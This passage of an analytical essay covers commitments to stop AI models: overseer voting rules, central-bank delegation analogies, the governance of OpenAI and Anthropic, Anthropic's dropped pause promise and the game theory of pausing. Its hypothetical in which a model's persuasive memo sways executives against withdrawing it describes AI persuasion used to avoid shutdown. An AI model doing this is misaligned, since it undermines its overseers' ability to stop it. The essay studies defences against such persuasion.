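On the other hand, organisations consist of people, who are still subject to present bias when they sit on a board. The tendency to choose weak penalties is probably stronger in organisations, because the executives who write a policy may have to bear the penalty themselves, and they can defend a weak one as flexibility.

People also keep some promises when there is no penalty for breaking them. *Can commitments cause counterpreferential choices?* (Messerli and Reuter, 2023) presents three studies in which people who had made a commitment sometimes chose an option they liked less. These results are encouraging for voluntary safety policies, but an effect that occurs only sometimes is poor protection against an epidemic.

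Commitment has also helped people bargaining against an opponent. *Commitment in sequential bargaining* (2026) studies versions of the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. When players could commit themselves in advance, they lost almost no money to refusals in the late rounds, while players of the ordinary game kept failing to reach deals. Some players committed themselves even when they could not benefit from it, much like the gym members who signed up to exercise less.

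Practice may improve such choices. According to Carrera and colleagues, the data-entry workers' demand for penalty contracts matched their self-control problems only after they had tried the contracts repeatedly. Executives will rarely have to withdraw a model, but they could rehearse it. In a drill, they would receive a realistic failed test result and a persuasive memo, and have to decide that evening whether to withdraw the model. If they postponed the withdrawal, they would learn that their penalty was too weak while they could still raise it.

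## Who may call off a stop, and how many must agree

Penalties and drills are meant to make the existing decision-makers more resolute, but an organisation can also change who decides. In the virus example, the three executives could grant the postponement even though their company stood to lose by the withdrawal. The company could instead give that power to somebody who gains nothing from sales and hears from neither the sales department nor the model. It could also require several people to agree, make them wait before their decision takes effect, and make the rule hard to change. Governments have tried most of these methods, often to protect rules about money.

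### Five overseers and one argument

Suppose five overseers judge independently whether to call off a stop, and a persuader has a 50% chance of winning over each of them. If all five must agree, the persuader's chance of success is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If any one of them can call off the stop alone, the chance is about 97%, because the persuader fails only if all five resist. But if the overseers all read the same memo, and it convinces either everybody or nobody, the chance is 50% however many must agree.

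Overseers also need to be able to cancel a withdrawal when the alarm is false. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that each overseer independently has a 90% chance of recognising a false alarm.

| Votes needed to override | Bad override, independent judgments | Bad override, one argument sways all alike | Justified override, independent judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 97% | 50% | almost 100% |
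| 3 of 5 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 4 of 5 | 19% | 50% | 92% |
| 5 of 5 | 3% | 50% | 59% |

Unanimity gives the best protection against persuasion, but it would keep a harmless model switched off after about four false alarms in ten. Requiring four votes might be better if needless stops do a lot of damage.

The safeguard depends on the withdrawal going ahead unless the overseers cancel it. If the model instead stays on until all five vote to withdraw it, a persuader needs to win over only one of them, and has a 97% chance of doing so.

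Real overseers are only partly independent of one another. Suppose that in one case out of five they all rely on the same argument and give way or hold out together, and that otherwise they judge independently. If all five must agree, the chance of a bad override is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3.1%, or about 12.5%. Doubling the number of overseers to ten lowers it only to about 10%, and adding more cannot bring it below that. Keeping five overseers but giving them more separate information, so that they rely on a shared argument half as often, lowers it further, to about 8%.

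The company could give one overseer the model's raw answers to grade by hand, and give another the results of a repeat test by an outside evaluator. Each could write down a vote before talking to the others, so that the first person to be persuaded does not persuade the rest. If they all asked the same AI system to summarise the evidence, they would again be relying on one source, even if each did so privately.

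Unanimity has a subtler weakness, which Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described in *Convicting the Innocent*, a 1998 paper on juries. When a verdict must be unanimous, one juror's vote matters only if all the others vote to convict. A calculating juror may reason that the others must then have seen strong evidence, and vote to convict despite having doubts. Overseers voting on an override could reason the same way. If all five did, each would be deferring to a judgment that none of the others had made. This would be easier to notice if overseers were asked to give reasons from their own evidence as well as a vote.

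### Choosing someone with different aims

The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) why a sensible government may be unable to keep to a good plan. In one of their examples, a government wants nobody to build houses on a flood plain and announces that it will not pay for dams. People build there anyway, because they expect the government to find the houses worth protecting once they exist. A promise to withdraw an AI model weakens in the same way when hospitals come to depend on the model.

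Kydland and Prescott applied the same reasoning to inflation. Prices that rise faster than people expected can raise employment for a while, so a government that has promised low inflation is tempted to allow a little more. Once people expect this, they build it into wages and prices, and the country gets higher inflation without the extra jobs.

In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed letting a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does set monetary policy. A small version of his model shows how much more. Suppose the public wants zero inflation and output two points above its normal level, and its loss is the sum of the squared deviations from these two targets. Each point of unexpected inflation raises output by one point. Unforeseen shocks raise or lower output by four points with equal probability, and the banker can respond to them after people have formed their expectations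 of inflation.

| Weight the banker gives to inflation, compared with the public | Average inflation (%) | Average loss to the public |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2 | 16 |
| Twice as much | 1 | 13.9 |
| Four times as much | 0.5 | 15.1 |
| Cares about nothing else | 0 | 20 |

A banker who shares the public's aims keeps trying to surprise people and produces only inflation. A stricter banker does this less but also softens shocks less. The best choice here is a banker who cares about inflation about twice as much as the public does, while one who is fanatical about inflation leaves the public worse off than if it had not delegated.

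An AI company could choose its overseers on the same principle. Suppose the executives would withdraw a model if they thought the chance it was dangerous was above 10%. An overseer who counted the harm twice as heavily would withdraw it above about 5%, so a persuader would have to lower her estimate further. She would also stop some models that the executives would reasonably have kept. And if the memo convinced her that the chance was 1%, she would keep the model despite her different aims.

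Susanne Lohmann refined Rogoff's proposal in 1992. In her model, the government does best to appoint a strict central banker and keep the right to overrule him, but to face a penalty if it does. The penalty deters the government from overruling him in ordinary times. Because the government would accept the penalty in an extreme emergency, he then gives way just enough to avoid being overruled. For a stop, the penalty might be that executives who override an overseer must publish their reasons and lose their bonuses.

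The evidence on central banks is encouraging but hard to interpret. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3% in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7% and 9% in Italy, New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Independence made no visible difference to growth or unemployment. But Adam Posen argued that countries with strong opponents of inflation, especially in finance, get both low inflation and independent central banks, so the legal arrangement may explain little by itself. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that how often central bank governors lost their jobs predicted inflation in developing countries, while legal independence did not.

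Legal independence also does not protect officials from persuasion. President Nixon wanted easy credit before the 1972 election, and the White House tapes record him pressing Arthur Burns, his former adviser and the chairman of the Federal Reserve, who could legally have ignored him. Credit did become easier and inflation later rose sharply, although economists still disagree about how much Nixon's pressure contributed.

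Bennett McCallum objected in 1995 that delegation only relocates the problem. A government tempted to break its promise will also be tempted to remove or overrule the person it appointed to keep it, so the protection depends on how hard it is to remove or overrule that person.

### How Congress escaped its own automatic cuts

The American deficit law of 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors, set limits on the federal deficit that fell every year and reached zero in 1991. If forecasts put the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, the law triggered automatic across-the-board spending cuts, though Congress exempted Social Security and many other programmes.

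The cuts depended on a forecast of the deficit, so optimistic assumptions helped to avoid them, and nothing happened if the actual deficit turned out higher. Congress also moved a military payday from one budget year to another to improve the figures. After the Supreme Court objected in 1986 to Congress's choice of official to trigger the cuts, Congress gave the job to the White House budget office. In 1987 Congress raised the deficit limits and put off the balanced budget until 1993. The deficit in 1990 was about $221 billion, compared with an original limit of $36 billion and a revised one of $100 billion. That autumn, with very large cuts due, Congress replaced the scheme with different spending rules.

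Congress tried again in 2011. It gave a twelve-member committee a few months to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If the committee failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. Half would fall on defence, which Republicans particularly wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, which mattered more to Democrats. The threat was supposed to force a compromise, but the committee didn't reach one. Congress postponed the cuts by two months, and then they took effect.

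In April, the aviation agency sent air traffic controllers home without pay to save money, which delayed flights. Within a week, Congress passed a law that let the agency move money to bring the controllers back. The Head Start preschool programme, whose families had less influence, lost about 57,000 places that year. Congress then raised the spending limits four times, in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019, relaxing them for every year from 2014 through 2021, when the scheme ended.

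Making the cuts automatic still mattered. They took effect in 2013 because the two parties could not agree on how to prevent them. Under the usual procedure, that disagreement would have blocked the cuts. But Congress had passed the rule by an ordinary vote and could repeal it the same way.

A delay between proposing a change and adopting it makes a commitment to stop harder to reverse. Norway's parliament can vote on a proposed constitutional amendment only after the next election, and then needs a two-thirds majority to pass it. A company could adopt a modest version by applying any weakening of its safety policy only to models it has not yet tested, so that nobody could lower the standard to pass a model that had just failed.

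### Binding yourself or binding others

Constitutions are the usual example of rules that are hard to amend. In *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), the social theorist Jon Elster treated them as a way for a society to bind itself, as Ulysses did. He largely withdrew the comparison in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). A society is not a single person whose calm self can bind a tempted one, and the people who write a constitution often want to bind their opponents or successors rather than themselves. They may also be less calm than their successors, since many countries have written their constitutions during revolutions or after defeats and have had to live with them in quieter times. And no outside power makes a nation follow its constitution.

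These doubts apply to AI companies too. Founders who write a strict safety policy may mainly be restricting future managers and investors. That can still be useful, since those people may be the ones who want to break the policy, but outsiders should ask whether the founders have kept a way out for themselves. A first stopping rule is also likely to reflect its author's mood, such as alarm after an accident or enthusiasm before a fundraising round.

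### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On paper, OpenAI's board was almost completely insulated from investors. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business and could dismiss the chief executive. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four days later, he was set to return. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

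The episode is the best-known test of whether a body set up to restrain an AI company can act against the wishes of nearly all its employees and investors. However, the board was not trying to stop an AI system. An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about safety, led to the dismissal.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to hire them. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. The directors had told staff and the public little about their reasons, so few people had grounds to defend them.

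This pressure was partly persuasion and partly something closer to coercion, because the staff could have quit and left the board in charge of an empty company. The directors' legal power did not protect them, since they could not run OpenAI without its employees. Delay did not help them either. Waiting lets an overseer recover from a clever argument, but it also gives opponents time to organise, as many of GPT-4o's users did after OpenAI removed it.

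In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove all its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

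That power to stop is real and is held by people other than the managers, but the committee has to decide to use it. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model's risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Two Foundation directors have more distance from the company. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

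The agreement could also change. If the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, one observer quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, gave the power to choose directors to a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five seats for trustees with no financial stake in the company. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) says the trustees were originally meant to elect one of five directors, and eventually three. Anthropic announced that the trustees' appointees became a majority of the board in 2026, when the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

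A single vacancy removed that majority. The board now has seven seats, four of which the Trust fills, but one of those four was empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*), so management regained the deciding vote.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, under rules that it set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Power over the company is now divided as follows:

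| Who | What they control |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of four of the seven directors |
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of votes on general matters |
| Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few specified matters |

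The founders' share loses its power once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the Trust's share has no expiry date, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026) that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one designated seat, or its removal of that director without cause, and put the matter to an employee vote. That vote matters because, without the seat, the trustees can be sure of only three of the seven directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and a co-founder, sits on the nominating committee. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If Anthropic's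 staff ever felt as OpenAI's did in 2023, they could have an influence without threatening to resign.

The trustees cannot switch anything off either. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them authority over strategy and daily management. They therefore act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice.

Anthropic's safety policy leaves most release decisions to two people, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy. They judge whether a risk report is adequate and decide what to do about the model, then inform the board and the Trust. But if the argument for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models being as dangerous, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. The three executives heard this kind of argument at midnight ("a rival will release one anyway").

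The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes to the policy itself, and the board approves them "in consultation with the LTBT". The Trust can object but cannot veto. A board convinced that a stopping rule was mistaken could therefore rewrite it alone, and the trustees could then only replace directors afterwards. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund suggest a simple addition, requiring the board's approval before the company deploys any model above a certain level of capability.

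The voting example also gives reason for caution because the board and the Trust receive the same risk report from the same two executives, along with staff comments on it. If the report is persuasive but wrong, approval by a second body adds little. Outside review could add more, and Anthropic promises it in certain cases and whenever the Trust asks for it. The Trust must approve the reviewer. A trustee who doubted a report could get a second opinion that the company's managers had not written, though the reviewer, like METR, would still depend on the company's data.

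### Unaccountable or ill-informed

The features that protect a body from persuasion can also let it ignore legitimate complaints. A patient harmed because trustees needlessly withdrew a hospital's AI system cannot vote them out. Shortly before Anthropic published its filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translation of a *Wall Street Journal* article, described the Trust as opaque and able to block important decisions under rules the company had not disclosed. Its trustees choose their own successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

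Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, offers a partial answer in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that elected politicians should delegate power to an independent body only when they can state a clear goal and the public can check whether the body is meeting it. For AI, a legislature could decide how much risk of an epidemic is tolerable, and an independent body could decide whether a particular model exceeds it. Only the second decision needs protection from customers and sales departments. But low risk is much harder to check than the low inflation that central banks aim for. If no epidemic happens, nobody can tell whether the overseers prevented one or stopped a harmless model.

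The other danger is that the people deciding know too little. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Anthropic's four trustees in October were an expert in global health, an expert in national security, a physicist and Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve from 2006 to 2014. They have wide experience, and Bernanke has run an institution that politicians try to influence. But Mowshowitz thinks they look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety. Like the three executives, they would have to rely on someone else to judge a virology test, and that person might work for the company.

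Giving overseers more information from the company would also give the company more chances to persuade them. The overseers would be better off with their own technical staff, who could question engineers, repeat tests and read the model's memo so that the overseers did not have to. The overseers could also take objections in writing and publish their replies, as courts do, instead of taking calls from the people affected.

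In Britain, the Treasury can take over decisions on interest rates from the central bank, but only in "extreme economic circumstances" and by a formal order. The order lapses after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case. These limits let the elected government keep final authority without making it easy to persuade it to intervene. A board that wanted to overrule its safety overseers and restart a model could likewise be required to issue a public order and get a second body's consent within a month, with the model shut down again when the order expires.

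## The pause promises of AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to pause if its models outgrew its safeguards. Up to then, it had never concluded that it had to pause. Dropping the promise removed the rule for future models too, whereas a board that overrules its safety overseers for a month leaves the rule in place for the next model. The company and its critics argued about the change in public, so the case shows in unusual detail how people come to give up a promise to stop.

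### The promise and its escape clause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic set out levels of ability and the safeguards each would require. According to Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not have the next level's safeguards ready in time.

The policy also contained an *escape clause*, a stated exception that lets the committed party set the commitment aside. METR, which developed the idea of such policies with Karnofsky, had recommended a demanding escape clause. He reprints it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Under that clause, a developer could keep building more capable models if it thought other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees,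 its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

Anthropic's 2023 clause applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if "a clearly bad actor" was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. The company widened the clause in the second version, of October 2024, to say that it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

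In the virus example, the argument that a rival was about to release a less protected model would not have justified continuing under the 2023 clause, but it might have under the 2024 clause. Writing a foreseeable excuse into a policy lets a company attach conditions to the excuse, as METR wanted, but it also shows every persuader exactly what to prove. Overseers can rarely check claims about a rival's unreleased model.

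Williams and Freund point out that the wider clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. Many people still took the promise to pause as binding, and the company did not correct them.

### Version 3.0

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but said that this was increasingly hard to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had dealt with the risk that its models might pursue goals of their own. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced both thresholds with one about as high as the upper threshold and dropped the promise to pause.

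Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025, so the company did not decide on it in one evening, although the timing looks suspicious. He also thinks that changing the policy at the last possible moment would have sent a much worse signal to other companies. On the other hand, Anthropic's leaders already thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. The company was revising the promise as the sacrifice it required came closer, which is when time inconsistency would make a revision likely. The record cannot show how much of the change came from time inconsistency and how much from what the company had learned.

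Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. The evidence about dangerous abilities had turned out too ambiguous to convince outsiders, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. As an example of the third, it cited a report in which the research institute RAND called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise on paper by defining later safeguards that were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

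Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. The company conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen".

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if competitors did not match them, and now starts with weaker ones, which it strengthens if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. Previously, someone inside the company had to argue for relaxing a safeguard, but now work continues unless someone successfully argues for adding one.

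### The promises that remain

In an appendix about competitors, Anthropic still makes some promises to delay. In the July 2026 version, these promises depend on "highly capable" models, meaning models that cross the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
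| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument for safety | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | To make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily to delay |

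The most likely situation falls between the first two rows. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will therefore seldom have clear evidence of a lead. The second promise lapses if even one competitor with a highly capable model is careless, or if Anthropic lacks strong evidence that the competitor is careful. Neither promise to delay applies when a rival is close behind and that rival or another is careless, which is also when the executives would hear the most urgent arguments for carrying on.

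Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate, which any company can do without a policy. The July version states that it would "strongly consider" doing so.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors had already made their promises depend on what rivals did. In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to stop developing models with the most dangerous class of abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

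OpenAI's clause is harder to abuse than Anthropic's 2024 clause because it depends on a release, which everyone can see, rather than on a forecast of what a rival is about to do. OpenAI must also announce any adjustment, which gives outsiders a chance to object. However, OpenAI itself judges whether the adjustment it wants to make adds little risk.

Google DeepMind committed itself less firmly. In the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Anthropic took a similar approach a year later.

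OpenAI had made a far more ambitious promise about rivals in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger.

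If every leading company kept such a promise, the race would end just as it became most dangerous. But OpenAI would have to judge whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to AGI to deserve help, and it could find fault with any competitor on either point. The promise was also easier to make in 2018, when OpenAI was a non-profit organisation without outside shareholders. Keeping it now would mean asking investors to give up the business they paid for, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking it.

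### The case for dropping the promise

Karnofsky writes that he never meant such policies to cause a voluntary pause. He wanted them to make companies work urgently on safeguards, test practices that the law might later require, and build agreement about the risks. For these purposes, he thinks it is enough that a company would be embarrassed to fall short of a public standard.

Karnofsky argues that the promise to pause was doing harm, because it put pressure on the company's risk assessments and set targets nobody could reach. The next thresholds seemed to require protecting model weights from thieves backed by governments. He saw no way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. Staff could try projects that were unlikely to succeed, or make small improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply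 soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own record than when trying to beat the world record.

The data-entry workers kept to modest targets, which supports part of this, but they also faced a penalty for missing them. Anthropic made its targets more modest and also removed the penalty. That left a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* of public goals, which the company explicitly says are not hard commitments.

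Karnofsky's last argument is that a company pausing alone would do no good. He expects such a pause to look like a false alarm in the grey zone, and to help rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a company is more persuasive in calling for a general slowdown when it is leading the race. He can imagine situations where pausing alone would be right, and has written a private document about them, but he doubts that anyone could define them well enough to base a commitment on them.

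A private list does not bind the company, and outsiders cannot tell whether its conditions have been met. Anthropic could give a sealed copy to the trustees who choose most of its directors. If the conditions were met and the company carried on, the trustees would at least know that it was departing from its earlier judgment and could ask why.

### The case against

Karnofsky expected people to object that Anthropic was no longer "binding ourselves to the mast", an image from the *Odyssey*. He accepted that the company had given the impression that it was bound in this way. One reader replied that Anthropic employees had used the same image more than a dozen times and had urged critics to hold the company to its thresholds. The reader considered the new version of the policy "a meaningful breaking of a promise", even though the policy had always allowed revisions.

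The same reader had told employees for years that no AI company could protect its models from state-backed hackers, and says they dismissed the warning. If this is true, it supports Karnofsky's claim that the target was out of reach, but it also suggests that Anthropic could have learned this before making the promise. People who believed the company in 2023 now have reason to discount its later promises, including the ones in its appendix.

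Williams and Freund add that Anthropic has given up a strong signal. Because a pause is costly, it would have shown that the company took the danger seriously, and it might have prompted governments to act. They do not expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but explains why it is going ahead. They also worry that other companies, many of which modelled their policies on Anthropic's, will weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return. The new system still relies mainly on Anthropic to set its own goals, judge its own progress and decide what to conceal.

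Their verdict is nonetheless mixed. They began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the policy. They value the roadmap and the regular *Risk Reports*, in which Anthropic must explain why it continues, including for models that only its own staff use. They also think admitting a constraint is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. If Anthropic had kept the old policy and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not.

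This verdict depends partly on their belief that Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway. But even an unreliable promise can have some effect. In the example from deterrence theory, an inspector who stopped only 30% of early releases still deterred the company. If Anthropic's staff had thought there was a 30% chance that it would stop training new models, they would have had a stronger reason to finish the safeguards on time than embarrassment alone.

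Amodei defends the strategy behind the policy, which keeps Anthropic among the leaders, as a "Race to the Top" in which its good practices put pressure on other companies to copy them. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better practices. He considers even the best of those practices "woefully inadequate", so he thinks they don't make up for the race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes in a footnote that a company can still pull others upward when it is not in the lead, though less strongly, so Anthropic would lose only some of its influence by pausing.

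### What the policy achieved

The policy changed what Anthropic did, though it never led to a pause. To meet its own standard, the company built classifiers, which filter dangerous requests. Karnofsky believes that without something like the policy, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to *jailbreaks*, tricks that get a model to answer forbidden requests. The work required many departments with other priorities to cooperate, and the public goal gave them a common reason to do so.

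It is uncertain how much protection this provides. The reader who accused Anthropic of breaking its promise guesses that anyone can still jailbreak any model with about ten hours' work, but admits spending only about five hours on the question. Karnofsky is unsure that the result was worth the effort. He also thinks the policy led the company to concentrate on a few prominent security measures, perhaps at the expense of many small ones.

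Publishing the reasoning helped too. Anthropic wrote a report in May 2025 to justify its new safeguards. When someone later proposed relaxing one, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update. This is a mild commitment device that works directly against persuasion, because an argument that convinces people in a meeting must also seem reasonable when published.

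OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's within a few months, and by March 2026 eleven companies in all had done so. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish safety frameworks. These are considerable results for a voluntary policy, but most of the evidence about the policy's effects inside Anthropic comes from the company itself and from one of the policy's main designers.

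### Who did the persuading

Nobody has reported that an AI system argued for dropping the promise to pause. The arguments on record came from people, and the most important was about competition. Anthropic's staff use its models heavily, so a model may have influenced a draft or an analysis, but everything in the public record can be explained without that.

This case is weak evidence about commitments in general. No tripwire requiring a pause had fired, the promise set no penalty for breaking it, and the company could rewrite it. Some of the arguments for the change may also have been right. But the promise did not survive two and a half years of ordinary discussion among colleagues who took the danger seriously. An organisation that fears a more persuasive AI should first ask whether a thoughtful employee with a year to make the case could talk it out of its promise.

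### Pausing as a game between rivals

Whether a company should pause depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Suppose two companies must each choose between pausing and racing. The table gives one company's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the rival pauses with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better if 4*p* exceeds 2 + *p*, so *p* must be above two-thirds.

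In this game both companies would like to pause together, but they lack trust in each other. A persuader can get one of them to race without mentioning safety, by making its executives doubt that the rival will pause. If the executives think there is an 80% chance that the rival will pause, pausing is worth 3.2 to them and racing 2.8. If the persuader lowers their estimate to 60%, pausing is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so they will race even though they think the technology is as dangerous as before.

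Suppose instead that a company racing alone gets 5, perhaps because it would dominate the market. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, so pausing would be better only if *p* were above 2, which is impossible for a probability. Each company races even if it is certain that the other will pause, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Trust alone cannot solve it, but a penalty for racing can help. With a penalty of 1.5, pausing would be better whenever *p* was above one-half. In the original game, the same penalty would lower the requirement from two-thirds to one-sixth.

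Karnofsky doubts that either game describes the real situation. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning". Such a company might value everyone racing at 5 and everyone pausing at 4, because it expected to overtake the leader. It would have no reason to sign an agreement, with or without a penalty. Only a law or evidence that convinced it of the danger could stop it.

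His view differs from his employer's official explanation, which presents the race as a collective action problem. Williams and Freund agree with the official explanation. The disagreement affects whether inspections could secure a pause. If companies would prefer a joint pause but do not trust each other, outside inspectors who can confirm that everyone has stopped may be enough. Inspectors will not be enough if some companies prefer the race, since they can only confirm that it is continuing.

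### Attempts to slow down together

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) under which developers would test their models for dangerous abilities. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its research and notify the others, who would then pause related work too. All of them would study the danger, put precautions in place and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. Public pressure, a contract, an auditor hired by all the developers, or law could hold developers to the scheme.

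If a rival also stops, a company can no longer justify continuing by arguing that the rival will release a similar model anyway. But the companies would need to trust each other's tests, and a company could be tempted to hide a bad result that would halt the whole industry. Alaga and Schuett also warned about competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

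The idea returned in July 2026, when employees of leading AI companies published a statement on pacing the frontier. On September 12, days after an Anthropic employee resigned over safety, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed on social media that development should be slower (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours.

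Amodei proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of development, and that the United States seek a safety understanding with China while keeping its chip export controls. His rivals endorsed the general aim of slowing down but did not say what would make them stop. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted a few days later that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

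Such endorsements are weak evidence of what a company will do. In both versions of the game, a company that means to race is better off if its rival pauses, since its payoff rises from 2 to 3 or 5. A company therefore has a reason to announce a pause whether or not it plans to pause. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game of the same type as the first. Endorsements can still help if employees and journalists can hold an executive to them.

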